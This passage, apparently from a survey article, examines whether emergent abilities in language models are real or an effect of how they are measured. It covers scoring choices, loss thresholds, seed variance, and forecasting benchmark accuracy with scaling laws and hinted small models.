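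Schaeffer and colleagues reply in an appendix that BLEU and ROUGE are less smooth than they look. BLEU multiplies together the shares of matching single words, pairs, triples and runs of four, so one zero makes the whole score zero. Even a three-word answer that matches its target perfectly scores zero, because it contains no run of four words. In their simulations of ROUGE-L-Sum, the version BIG-Bench uses, the score fell steeply when the error rate per token rose from 5% to 10%. This is a good answer for those two scores, but the appendix has no similar analysis of BLEURT.

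Gwern Branwen, a writer who had collected early examples of emergent abilities, objected that people introduced the smoother scores only afterwards, to explain jumps that everyone already knew about. They had chosen accuracy before anyone had looked at how it changed with scale, and it often matches what they want from a model. With hindsight, one can always find a transformation that straightens a rising curve, but that is not the same as predicting the curve in advance.

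The charge applies better to token edit distance than to the Brier score, which dates from 1950 and was already part of BIG-Bench. A defender of the paper answered that partial credit would be obvious even to someone who had never heard of emergence, and predicted that most benchmarks would continue to show no jumps under these two scores. MMLU was an exception. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) tested 56 models on MMLU and found that the sharp rise remained under the Brier score. They found the same on HellaSwag and the science questions of ARC Challenge when they rewrote those benchmarks in MMLU's format.

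### Why the wrong options matter

Scores on multiple-choice tests are harder to smooth out than scores on arithmetic tests because they depend on more than the probability of the right answer. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced how a smooth quantity turns into an erratic one. They followed each question separately across five model families and twelve benchmarks.

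The calculation starts with the log-probability that the model gives to the correct answer out of everything it could have written. Undoing the logarithm gives an ordinary probability. The tester then looks only at the listed options and works out the correct one's share of their total:

$$p_{\text{share}} = \frac{p(\text{correct option})}{\sum_i p(\text{option } i)}.$$

From the shares, the tester calculates either the Brier score or accuracy, which here means multiple-choice grade.

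At each stage, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues measured how closely the result for each question followed the amount of computation used in training, using a rank correlation that is 1 if every increase in computation brings a better result. The table gives the share of ARC Challenge questions with a correlation above 0.75.

| Quantity | Questions with a correlation above 0.75 |
|---|---|
| Log-probability of the correct answer | About 90% |
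| Probability of the correct answer | Same, since the order of the models doesn't change |
| Correct option's share | About 40% |
| Brier score | Almost the same as for the share |
| Accuracy | Lower still |

The big loss comes at the division, when the wrong options first enter the calculation. Suppose a model gives 40% to the correct answer of a four-option question. The model is right if the other 60% is split evenly, with 20% on each wrong option, but it is wrong if all 60% goes to one wrong option, even though the correct answer still has 40%.

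A two-option example shows how this can produce a jump. A small model assigns 0.1% probability to the right answer, 0.12% to the wrong one, and the rest to text that is neither option. A larger model assigns them 10% and 12%. The probability of the right answer has grown a hundredfold, but it is still only 45% of the total for the two options, so the model still gets the question wrong. The next model assigns them 20% and 15%, and gets the question right.

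In real models, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together as computation increases, because a model that has learned what plausible answers look like will favour all of them. Wei and colleagues had seen this in LaMDA in 2022. On three multiple-choice tasks, the losses on right and wrong options fell together as the smaller models grew, then separated at about the size where accuracy began to rise sharply.

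The final drop, from the Brier score to accuracy, comes partly from the method. Accuracy on one question can only be 0 or 1. Even if all the models below some size get a question wrong and all the larger ones get it right, the correlation exceeds 0.75 only when the switch falls in the middle half of the models. This doesn't affect the much larger drop at the division, because both quantities there are continuous.

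Averaging over many questions doesn't solve the problem, because shifts of probability between wrong options don't cancel out. The effect of each shift on accuracy depends on whether either option was close to overtaking the right answer. For a given probability on the right answer, the probability on the wrong ones can vary by several orders of magnitude. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues suggest forecasting the probability of each wrong option on each question separately, but they don't show that anyone can do this accurately.

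These results also limit what we can conclude from the LaMDA experiment, where the Brier score removed the jumps. On individual questions, the Brier score follows computation much less closely than the log-probability of the correct answer does, because it also depends on the probabilities the model gives the wrong options. A model's score on a whole benchmark may therefore improve smoothly and still be hard to forecast.

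### Small models that have not learned the format

A model can also get a multiple-choice question wrong because it hasn't learned how such questions work, even if it has learned the answer. MMLU requires a letter as the answer, and small models strongly tend to choose A whatever the question. A model that always chooses A scores at about chance level, and adding more questions would only confirm that score.

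Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested this by further training models from before November 2023 on multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, measuring their MMLU scores along the way. They call this training on the test task, as opposed to cheating by training on the test questions themselves. To find where scores began to rise, they fitted a curve that stays at chance level up to some amount of computation and then rises linearly with the logarithm of computation. They also fitted a straight line with no flat part and calculated how much of the variation in scores it explained.

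| Practice questions | Computation at which MMLU scores start to rise (FLOPs) | Variation explained by a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 × 10²² | 63% |
| 6,400 | 5.6 × 10²¹ | 80% |
| 16,000 | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 91% |
| 64,000 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ | 95% |

With practice, accuracy began to rise at about a twentieth of the computation needed without it. The starting point moved from roughly the scale of Pythia 6.9B, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, to that of Pythia 410M, which has 410 million. The test questions and the scoring method stayed the same.

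Practice could have taught the small models facts as well as the format. A second experiment by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues avoids this problem because it involves no extra training. They asked the questions as a cloze test, in which the model never sees the list of options. The tester calculates the probability the model assigns to the text of each possible answer and takes the most probable as its choice. MMLU accuracy then rose more smoothly with scale.

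For the same amount of computation, models from after November 2023 beat older ones by about seven points on ordinary MMLU, but the gap on the cloze version was small and not statistically significant. This suggests that the newer models were mainly better at answering multiple-choice questions and had little extra knowledge.

Practice similarly shifted the rise on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The explanation is less clear there because the extra training consisted of about 600,000 worked maths examples, some 200 million tokens, and a small model could learn a good deal of real maths from that.

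## Jumps that remain under fine measurement

Neither a shortage of questions nor all-or-nothing marking can explain the sharp rise in MMLU scores. *Small-Scale Experiments* similarly concludes from the wider literature that a careful choice of score removes some irregular scaling but not all of it.

### A threshold in training loss

Most scaling curves have large gaps between models. For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained their own models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them repeatedly during training to get closely spaced measurements. The three main models had 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and saw 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each. The researchers saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens, roughly 200 in all, and plotted benchmark scores against training loss instead of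 model size.

Checkpoints with the same loss scored about the same, whichever model they came from. On eight of the twelve benchmarks, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four, they stayed at chance until the loss reached about 2.2 and then began to rise. These four were MMLU, the Chinese exam benchmark C-Eval, GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. Another 28 training runs, which used models of up to 6 billion parameters and at most 500 billion tokens, ended near chance on the same four.

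For MMLU and C-Eval, Du and colleagues then replaced accuracy with two continuous scores, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score. All three measures became better than chance at about the same loss. The Brier score improved before that threshold, but a model can improve its Brier score without learning any answers. If the correct letters are spread evenly over A to D, a model that always puts 100% on A has a Brier score of 1.5, and one that gives every letter 25% has a score of 0.75. Only scores below 0.75 are evidence of ability, and the models reached those only after the threshold.

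This argument also applies to the LaMDA tasks where the Brier score had removed the jumps. Du and colleagues suspect that Schaeffer and colleagues divided each Brier score by the number of options, which would put the chance level at 0.25 for two options and 0.16 for five. If they are right, only the largest LaMDA model beat chance on the four tasks, and the smaller models' scores improved smoothly without any gain in ability.

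The evidence on school maths is weaker. GSM8K has 1,319 problems, and Du and colleagues report only exact match for it. A model that solved one problem in 1,000 would have a 27% chance of getting none right, so models on the flat part of the curve could still solve a problem occasionally.

A continuous score also doesn't show whether the small models could handle MMLU's format. Du and colleagues point out that scores on RACE, a reading test with similar multiple-choice prompts, improved from the start, and they attribute the difference to MMLU's harder questions. This is evidence against the format being the whole explanation. A cloze version of MMLU, with no letters to choose from, would have tested the format's effect more directly.

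The figure of 2.2 applies only to the training text and tokenizer used. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) reports that training data strongly affects how training loss translates into loss on other tasks, while model architecture and optimisation settings have little effect. Different abilities can also have different thresholds. In *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025), small models of several sizes learned to recall a sequence from earlier in the prompt. They all learned to resume the sequence at a loss of around 0.065, but to continue it at a little over 0.1.

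### A corner or a break

A threshold at 2.2 does not mean that the curve has a break there. Du and colleagues describe performance on an emergent ability as

$$\text{performance}(L) = \begin{cases} f(L) & \text{if } L < \eta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $L$ is the training loss, $\eta$ is the threshold, chance level counts as 0, and $f$ rises as the loss falls. If $f$ started well above zero, the curve would have a break. But they observe that scores climb gradually after the threshold, so $f$ starts near zero and the curve has a corner.

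Even a corner is hard to tell apart from a tight bend. Suppose accuracy stays at chance until the loss reaches 2.2, then gains one percentage point for every further fall of 0.01. The curve

$$100\,w\,\ln\!\left(1+e^{(2.2-L)/w}\right), \quad w = 0.005,$$

has no corner anywhere. It differs from the first curve by at most 0.35 points, at a loss of exactly 2.2, and by only 0.06 points at 2.19 or 2.21. Even the larger gap is within MMLU's random error, so a single checkpoint at the threshold could not distinguish the two curves.

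If loss fell with model size at the rate Kaplan and colleagues found, going from 2.2 to 1.8 would take about 14 times as many parameters, so the climb would be fairly gradual. Like the tasks that sped up beyond Hu and colleagues' law, it would still be hard to forecast from smaller models, because one can't tell from chance-level scores where the rise will begin.

### Two clusters of results from one training recipe

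A scaling curve usually has one model per size. A number called the seed determines each model's random starting parameters and the random order of its training data. Models that differ only in their seed perform very differently on some tasks.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained 200 small models at each of several sizes to add numbers of up to 35 digits. They then tested each model on 64,000 sums of 40-digit numbers, enough to measure its accuracy finely. The models wrote their answers backwards and had hints to help them line up the digits.

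At many sizes, the models fell into two clusters, one with low accuracy and one with high. The most common score jumped abruptly as size increased. The share of models with more than 20% accuracy generally rose gradually, as did the average accuracy of those models.

Both can be true. Suppose a model scores 90% if it learns the task and 2% if it doesn't, and the share of seeds for which the model learns it rises steadily over six model sizes.

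| Model size | Seeds that learn the task | Average score over all seeds | Most likely score of one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 6% | 2% |
| 2 | 20% | 20% | 2% |
| 3 | 40% | 37% | 2% |
| 4 | 60% | 55% | 90% |
| 5 | 80% | 72% | 90% |
| 6 | 95% | 86% | 90% |

The average over seeds rises by 14 to 18 points per step. A developer who trains one model per size cannot see that trend, because every model scores either 2% or 90%. There is a 55% chance that the developer gets a row of failures followed by a row of successes, which would look like a sudden ability. In another 44% of cases, the score falls from 90% to 2% at least once as the models grow. With more test questions, the developer would measure both scores more precisely, but the jump would remain. More seeds would reveal the trend, but when about half the models of a given size score 90%, estimating that share to within ten points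 takes about 100 training runs at that size.

Exact match could have created the two clusters by turning small differences between models into large ones. Zhao and colleagues therefore also scored each answer by the highest loss on any of its tokens. They used the highest loss rather than the average because one wrong token makes the whole sum wrong, and an average over 40 digits would hide it. This score changes continuously with the model's probabilities, but the results still formed two clusters.

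One change over scale was sudden even across all seeds. None of the smallest models could add the longer numbers, but a cluster of successful runs appeared once models had three layers, or two attention heads per layer. (Attention heads are the parts of a model that fetch information from earlier tokens.) Zhao and colleagues interpret this as the minimum capacity for the task. The successful runs appeared at a smaller model size than the jump in the most common score, so someone who did only one run per size would probably place the threshold too high.

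They looked for the same pattern in Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba. Training many large models from scratch would have cost too much, so they took finished models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and reset the weights of the last attention layer and the output layer to random values. They then continued training on a mixture of news text and MMLU practice questions. The main text reports 80 runs per mixture, but an appendix reports 20 for the larger model.

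With 5% practice questions in the mixture, most of the 0.5-billion-parameter models scored near zero on MMLU. With 10%, they split into a cluster near zero and a cluster at 25% or above. With more than 20%, all 80 scored around 25% or higher. The 1.5-billion-parameter models reached that level with 10%.

The split at 10% remained when the researchers measured loss on the answers instead of accuracy. In a statistical test for multiple peaks, the probability of getting such results from a single-peaked distribution was below 0.001. Loss on the training text had only one peak, so the runs that failed on MMLU had not simply trained badly overall.

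The models scoring near zero, far below chance, were failing to give a valid letter, so the two clusters mainly separate models that relearned the format from models that didn't. The runs also shared most of their starting parameters, so they are an imperfect substitute for independently trained models.

Another experiment avoids both problems. Zhao and colleagues trained small models from scratch on artificial English sentences and tested whether they could turn statements into questions. The training examples fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler wrong one. Models with three layers scored around 70% on sentences where the two rules give different answers. With six layers, most of the 80 models scored 100% and some scored 0%, and the models' scores on a continuous measure again formed more than one cluster.

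### Easy and hard questions that cancel out

A curve can also be flat because it averages changes in opposite directions. *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wu and Lo, 2025) tested 56 open models on MMLU and sorted the questions into ten groups by difficulty. Its continuous score, $-(1-p_{\text{share}})^2$, depends only on the correct option's share of the probability.

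On the easiest questions, performance improved with scale, got worse, and then improved steadily. On the hardest ones, it got worse before it improved. Below about $3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOPs of training computation, these trends roughly cancelled and the overall score stayed flat. Above that, both groups improved and the overall score rose sharply. Imagined accuracies on a test with equal numbers of easy and hard questions show the effect:

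| Model, smallest first | Easy questions | Hard questions | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 20% | 25% |
| 2 | 45% | 5% | 25% |
| 3 | 35% | 15% | 25% |
| 4 | 60% | 35% | 47.5% |

Doubling the number of questions of each kind would give the same 25% three times, with smaller error bars, whereas splitting the existing questions by difficulty reveals the changes.

One of MMLU's easy questions asks which of four things is made from cacao seeds. The Pythia model with 70 million parameters gave chocolate a probability of 37%, the 160-million model gave it 71%, and the 1-billion model gave it 32%. Wu and Lo compare this pattern to double descent, in which test error falls, rises and then falls again as models grow.

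Hard questions often contain a distraction. One question is in which direction heat doesn't flow according to the second law of thermodynamics. Models below the threshold assigned an average probability of 29% to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be right without the "doesn't", and only 18% to the correct answer. A model that can partly interpret a question may choose the distracting answer more often than one that can't interpret it at all.

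The sorting method could exaggerate the pattern, because Wu and Lo defined difficulty by the scores of the same small models whose trends they plotted. Suppose small models were guessing, with more confidence as they grew. The questions they happened to get right would land in the easy groups and the rest in the hard groups, so the trends would diverge by chance alone. When Wu and Lo sorted three benchmarks without jumps the same way, including ARC and HellaSwag, the opposing trends did not appear, which suggests that sorting is not the whole cause. A stronger check would be to sort the questions using half of the small models and plot the trends of the other half.

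The choice of score also matters. Plain accuracy on the hardest groups fell to near zero and did not clearly recover. When Wu and Lo used a score based on the correct answer's raw probability instead of its share, the sharp rise disappeared on two BIG-Bench tasks, arithmetic and questions in Persian, but remained on MMLU. For the Persian questions, however, the raw-probability score was a poor guide to accuracy, with a correlation of 0.60 compared with 0.88 for the share.

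### Sudden changes during a single training run

Comparing checkpoints of one model removes differences in size and training recipe. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, researchers at New York University compared checkpoints of Pythia models at five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size. They tracked the probability of the correct next token, a continuous score, on one question per task. In one task, the model saw a string of tokens, then the same string without its last token, and had to supply the missing token.

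The correct token's probability stayed very low for much of training and then jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints. The timing of the jump varied with the random seed, and some small models never learned the task. At 160 and 410 million parameters, models learned it with all ten seeds, and larger models learned it earlier on average.

The researchers also found a cause inside the models. An attention head's pattern determines how much it draws on each earlier token. To repeat a string, some heads had to learn to attend to the previous token and others to the first copy of the string. The researchers took the patterns of up to 16 heads from the checkpoint just after the jump and inserted them into the checkpoint just before it. The earlier checkpoint then showed most of the later one's gain, so learning these patterns had been the main obstacle.

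These jumps may still be steep but smooth rises. Most Pythia checkpoints are 1,000 training steps apart, or about two billion tokens, and the probability could climb continuously between them. The models were also small and the tasks elementary.

Averaging over more test questions would have hidden these jumps, because different questions from the same task jumped at different times. If each of 100 questions switched from wrong to right at a different checkpoint, the average score would rise steadily by one point per checkpoint, even though every question changed abruptly. A smooth curve on a large test set is therefore weak evidence that a model gradually learned to answer each question.

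Other measurements also show some parts changing suddenly while the total changes smoothly. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) splits a model's loss into components and finds sudden changes in some of them while the ordinary loss falls smoothly. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) compares the probabilities of grammatical and ungrammatical versions of a sentence. For most types of grammar, the gap widened over the same stretch of training in which accuracy rose, but this change was not visible in the training loss.

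Sudden and gradual changes can occur in the same training run. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) reports that a model's internal signals for moral and emotional tone went from chance to their final level within 1,000 steps, while signals for sentence structure grew gradually. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that language models' representations of numbers developed smoothly. But with one common training method, a separate model trained only on three-digit addition suddenly began to solve new sums under one random seed and never did under another.

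A jump during training happens to one model as it sees more data, while a jump over scale is a difference between finished models. A fixed training length can link the two. For example, four models of increasing size might suddenly learn a task after 300,000, 200,000, 133,000 and 89,000 steps, each needing about a third fewer steps than the one before. If every run stops at 143,000 steps, as Pythia's did, the two smaller models fail completely and the two larger ones succeed. With runs of 300,000 steps, all four would succeed and there would be no jump over scale. If learning times also vary by seed, the share of models that learn in time can rise gradually with scale, as it did in the experiments by Zhao and colleagues.

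### Which explanations each design excludes

The designs above differ in how well they rule out Schaeffer and colleagues' three causes of false jumps. None rules out a steep but smooth curve, because each leaves gaps between the models or checkpoints measured.

| Study | Too few questions | Harsh score | Gaps between models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Excluded for MMLU, not for GSM8K | Excluded for MMLU and C-Eval | Largely excluded by about 200 checkpoints |
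| Zhao and colleagues | Excluded for addition | Excluded as the cause of the two clusters | Not excluded for Qwen2.5, which had only two sizes |
| Wu and Lo | Excluded for MMLU | Excluded for MMLU, not for arithmetic or Persian | Reduced by 56 models, but these come from 19 families with different training |
| *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* | Irrelevant to a jump on one question, though the result may not hold for others | Excluded | Excluded within a run, down to the spacing of checkpoints |

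## Whether small models' scores predict large models' scores

Even under fine measurement, how smoothly scores rise may not show whether they can be predicted. Forecasting is the strictest test of the measurement explanation because the predictions are made before the results are known. OpenAI's HumanEval forecast for GPT-4 and most of the PassUntil forecasts were close on problems that small models sometimes solved. Other researchers have since tried forecasting a wider range of tasks, including some on which small models score near zero.

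### How often a simple law fits

A downstream scaling law relates a model's score on a task people care about, such as answering questions, to the model's scale or loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked how often a simple one works. They took another team's results for 46 tasks and asked whether each score $y$ followed

$$y = a\,e^{cx} + b,$$

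where $x$ measures a model's error in predicting held-out text, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are constants fitted to each task. Plotted against $e^{cx}$, such scores form a straight line.

Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%, lay close to a straight line. On some of the other 28, scores got worse as models became better at predicting text, or changed direction. Others were very noisy or showed no trend. The rest, called "breakthrough" tasks, followed an S-shaped curve. Lourie and colleagues give no numerical cut-off for a close fit, so the exact percentage depends on their judgement.

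It also doesn't measure the share of forecasts that would succeed. A formula designed for S-shaped curves might have predicted scores on some of the breakthrough tasks. But where a line fits all the models well, the small models' scores alone might not have been enough to draw it.

Seemingly minor choices, such as which held-out text to measure $x$ on, changed the trends. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two large text collections, C4 and RedPajama. On HellaSwag, both kinds of model followed the same curve when they measured $x$ on C4, but the models trained on C4 seemed much better when they measured it on computer code. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, switching between the two held-out texts reversed which models were ahead.

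The researchers also compared two teams' models on ten shared tasks. On CommonsenseQA, one team's scores changed direction with scale while the other's improved steadily, but the teams had offered different numbers of answer options. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one team's models showed no trend because their losses covered too narrow a range. They left another task, SIQA, out of the analysis because a widely used testing program had contained wrong answers for it.

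Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance* found that overall scores on BIG-Bench and MMLU, which average over many tasks, were moderately predictable from training computation, and more predictable than scores on individual tasks.

In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu and colleagues argue that no simple family of formulas fits every task. They instead train a neural network to predict a model's later accuracy from its earlier accuracy and its losses on individual tokens.

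### Forecasts from models already above chance

Krajewski and colleagues had more success with models trained by a single recipe. They carried out 130 training runs on up to 350 billion tokens. Among the runs with 20 tokens per parameter, they fitted their log-accuracy law, $-\log(\text{accuracy}) = A/C^{\alpha}$, to those that used between $3 \times 10^{18}$ and $6 \times 10^{21}$ FLOPs. They then forecast the scores of larger runs in this group, which used up to 6.7 times as much computation as the largest fitted run. The error averaged 2.0 percentage points over twelve benchmarks, ranging from 0.5 on SciQ, a set of science questions, to 5.6 on GSM8K.

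These results conflict less with those of Lourie and colleagues than they seem to. The log-accuracy law can describe an S-shaped curve, which Lourie and colleagues counted as irregular. Krajewski and colleagues also chose popular benchmarks and kept the training data fixed. When they trained another set of models only on C4, the models' scores on code and maths stayed near chance, so a forecast of when an ability will appear applies only to models trained on the same data.

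Many forecasters work in two steps, predicting a continuous score from the amount of training computation and then accuracy from that score. Krajewski and colleagues found that the average error was about three times as large with this method as with predicting accuracy directly. The two-step formulas often fitted the smaller runs very well, but small errors in the first step grew in the second.

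The rule mentioned earlier, that a run counts only if it scores at least five points above chance, limits this success. In the worked example, it would exclude models A and B, and model C would fall almost exactly at the cutoff. An ordinary test of 2,000 questions measures a score of 5% to within about one point, so test size hardly matters in the range that remains. The forecasts show that improvement is predictable once a model has visibly begun to succeed, but they can't show whether anyone could have predicted the start of that success.

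More attempts per problem bring weaker models into the visible range. Krajewski and colleagues extended their law to pass@k on programming problems:

$$\log(-\log Q) = \log A + \alpha \log C + \beta \log k + \delta \log C \log k,$$

where $Q$ is pass@k. (Here $\alpha$ is negative, because failure becomes rarer with scale.) The last term allows extra attempts to help large models more than small ones, as they did on HumanEval. The researchers fitted the formula to smaller runs with up to 32 attempts. On the remaining data, which had more computation or more attempts, the average error was 2.8 points.

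Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, tested how far such forecasts can reach. They used checkpoints of eight Pythia models, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, on 128 problems each from GSM8K and MATH. Their first law was

$$-\log(\text{pass@}k) = E_0(k) + \frac{C_0(k)}{C^{\alpha(k)}},$$

with three constants fitted separately for each $k$. They hid the score of the largest fully trained model and forecast it from cheaper checkpoints. With one or 100 attempts per problem, forecasts on GSM8K became reliable only when the fit included checkpoints within about a hundredfold of the target's computation. With 10,000 attempts, the limit was nearer to thirtyfold.

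Within that range, the error in $-\log(\text{pass@}k)$ was about 10%. The same relative error amounts to far fewer percentage points when success is rare. A forecast with this error would fall between about 47% and 54% if the true rate were 50%, and between about 1.4% and 3.0% if it were 2%.

The fitted constants also show why extrapolating further is risky. For single attempts, $E_0$ was about 2, so the first law implies that accuracy could never exceed $e^{-2}$, or 14%, however much computation was used. A second law, which treated parameters and training tokens separately, gave an $E_0$ of 3.87, which lowers the ceiling to 2%. The second law fitted the existing models more closely but predicted the largest one only about as well as the first did. By about 300 attempts per problem, neither law implied a ceiling.

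A third law used the probability that a model gives to a reference solution as its input, instead of computation. Its constants barely changed even when Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues fitted it to checkpoints trained with 100,000 times less computation than the target. But a developer would also have to forecast that probability for a model that doesn't exist yet, which brings back the two-step problem.

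### Giving small models part of the solution

When every small model scores near zero, a developer can make the test easier by a controlled amount. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, do this by giving models hints. The hint level $H$ is zero on the original test and rises as the model gets more help. They tried three kinds of hint:

- **Truncation:** the prompt includes the first part of a worked solution, with $H$ setting the fraction shown.
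- **Masking:** the prompt includes the whole solution, but with a random share $1-H$ of its words hidden.
- **Logit mixing:** a stronger model, the teacher, helps to choose each token as the small model writes.

Logits are the raw numbers that a model converts into token probabilities. In logit mixing, the combined logits are

$$z_{\text{model}} + H\,z_{\text{teacher}},$$

so the small model writes alone when $H$ is zero, and the teacher increasingly takes over as $H$ grows.

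Accuracy rose smoothly with the hint level, and more help had much the same effect as a larger model. Van Adrichem and colleagues describe both effects with one joint law. Leaving aside lower and upper limits for the moment, it is

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}, \quad \text{with } s = uC + vH + w,$$

where $C$ is now the base-10 logarithm of training computation, or of the parameter count, and $u$, $v$ and $w$ are fitted constants. Plotted against $s$, accuracy follows an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid.

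Suppose a tenfold increase in scale adds 1.5 to $s$, half a solution adds 3, and the smallest model starts at −6.

| Scale (smallest model = 1) | Accuracy without a hint | Accuracy with half the solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 1.1% | 18% |
| 100 | 4.7% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 18% | 82% |

In this example, giving a model half the solution raises its score as much as a hundredfold increase in scale. Someone who knew this could test the second model with half the solution, see a score of 18%, and forecast that the largest model would also score 18% without a hint. In practice, the researchers estimate this equivalence from the small models' scores at many hint levels.

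The full law adds a floor $F$, a lower limit $B$ and an upper limit $A$:

$$\text{accuracy} = \max\!\left(F,\; B + \frac{A-B}{1+e^{-s}}\right).$$

The formula includes a floor, so accuracy can stay flat up to some scale and then rise. This builds a sharp corner into the formula, but with enough help the small models' scores are already on the rising part.

A hint can raise scores without improving forecasts. As a control, van Adrichem and colleagues gave the correct answer with probability $H$ and otherwise let the model try. A model with unhinted accuracy $a$ then scores $H + (1-H)a$, so any two models that start at zero have identical scores at every hint level. The researchers prove that such a hint adds no information for forecasting. Pass@k worked better when they treated it as a hint and counted each doubling of attempts as one more level, but it did worse than masking and truncation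 combined.

### Forecasts for the Delphi models

The most detailed test used Delphi, a model ladder from the open research project Marin. It covers twelve amounts of training computation, from $3 \times 10^{18}$ to $10^{23}$ FLOPs, and models with 447 million to 25 billion parameters. According to *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, Marin's notes on one of the smaller models, accuracy stays near chance below about $10^{21}$ FLOPs even while the underlying probabilities improve smoothly. Before the largest Delphi run, Marin forecast its loss to within 0.2%, using 1/300 of the computation.

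Accuracy was harder to forecast. The largest model solved 25.9% of the 256 GSM8K problems in the test. Van Adrichem and colleagues fitted their joint law, with logit mixing, to models trained with at most $10^{20}$ FLOPs, and it forecast that score to within three points. A two-parameter sigmoid fitted to the same models' unhinted scores gave a forecast that was 13 points too low. Adding models trained with up to $10^{22}$ FLOPs reduced the error only to 12 points.

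The three-point figure comes from one of nine fits, each using a different number of small models. The average error over all nine was 3.3 points, and the worst was 6.6, from the fit whose largest model used 0.03% of the target model's computation. All nine fits forecast the same model's score, and only one random seed exists at that scale. The researchers already knew that score, so these are tests on past data, unlike Marin's forecast of the loss.

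Random seeds had a large effect. The researchers trained additional small models and averaged the scores of runs that used the same amount of computation, which gave an average error of 3.3 points. With only the original run at each scale, the average error was 10.2 points. As in the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, more test questions could not have replaced the additional runs.

Two-step forecasting did badly on the same ladder. When van Adrichem and colleagues fitted both steps to small models only, they forecast almost zero accuracy and missed by 16 to 24 points. Bits per byte on the reference solutions improved, but the second step, which relates bits per byte to accuracy, was still fitted to models with almost no accuracy. Marin avoids this by fitting the second step to other developers' stronger models. This second step worked better, but the target lay on the steepest part of the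 curve, where small errors in bits per byte caused large errors in accuracy. The method also wouldn't be available to a developer training the world's strongest model, who would have no stronger models to use.

Logit mixing needs a stronger model as well as worked solutions. Here the stronger model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, which had the solution in its prompt. Masking and truncation need only the solutions, which small models may be unable to use. Under truncation, Delphi models below $10^{22}$ FLOPs got at most 12% right, even when given the entire solution except the answer. Under masking, every model from $9 \times 10^{18}$ FLOPs upwards scored above 7% with half the words hidden.

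Copying may explain part of that difference. The researchers removed the final answer line from GSM8K solutions. For truncation, they also hid any other occurrence of the answer, but they do not mention doing this for masking. If the answer remained in the last line of working, a small model could sometimes copy it.

They also tested masking and truncation on four released model families, averaging the two forecasts. Counting Delphi, the average beat the unhinted sigmoid in 17 of 19 comparisons. Across all the families and benchmarks, its median error was 4.3 points, compared with 21 for the standard method. However, the sigmoid is easy to beat when its inputs are near zero, because almost any slope fits them.

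Logit mixing at first failed in one of these families, Qwen2.5. With the same $H$, smaller models sometimes scored higher than larger ones because they received more effective help. When the model and teacher disagreed on the best token, the teacher's choice ranked first after mixing 51% of the time for the model with 0.5 billion parameters, compared with 37% for the one with 7 billion. The smaller model's logits were less spread out, so the teacher's logits could override them more easily. Rescaling the teacher's logits, a correction the researchers chose after seeing the problem, largely restored the expected order and cut the forecast error for the largest model from 6.4 to 4.8 points.

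### Trends among scores near zero

The Delphi results also test whether correct answers become more common before the sudden rise. Below $10^{22}$ FLOPs, every group of models scored between 0.5% and 2% without hints. Each group had three seeds, each with 64 answers to each of 256 problems, for a total of 49,152 answers, so the sampling error was less than 0.07 percentage points. The small models clearly gave some correct answers, and more samples would have added little.

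But these scores don't fit the lower end of the curve that leads to 25.9%. Delphi models trained with $10^{21}$ FLOPs scored at most 2%. A log-accuracy law that passes through 2% at $10^{21}$ FLOPs and 25.9% at $10^{23}$ would give the smallest models about three successes in ten million attempts. They succeeded at least once in 200 attempts, so accuracy rose far less between the smallest models and $10^{21}$ FLOPs than the law predicts.

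Guessing could produce such a floor. GSM8K answers are whole numbers, many of them small, so a model that has learned to end with a plausible number will sometimes be right. A few very easy problems could also keep the average up. Counting the successes on each problem would help distinguish these explanations, especially if researchers compared problems with common answers, such as 10, to problems with unusual ones.

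The scores may still have risen slightly with scale, within the range of 0.5% to 2%. The sigmoid fitted to models with up to $10^{20}$ FLOPs forecast about 13% for the largest model, but it would have been flat if those models' scores had been flat. To reach 13% from 2% at $10^{20}$ FLOPs, the curve would have to start at about 0.7%. However, the same kind of fit to only the three smallest groups forecast too high a score, so the slope depended heavily on which models were included.

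Van Adrichem and colleagues treat the whole range as a noise floor, a constant 2.5% in their joint law. Their forecast therefore relied mainly on how the small models responded to help and little on those models' rare unaided successes.

Their results for released models show that near-zero scores can be informative on one test but not on another. AIME is an American mathematics competition whose answers are all whole numbers from 0 to 999. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) consists of very hard questions written by experts. To rank weak models reliably, the researchers collected up to 4,096 answers to each of 60 AIME problems and 1,024 to each of 176 HLE questions.

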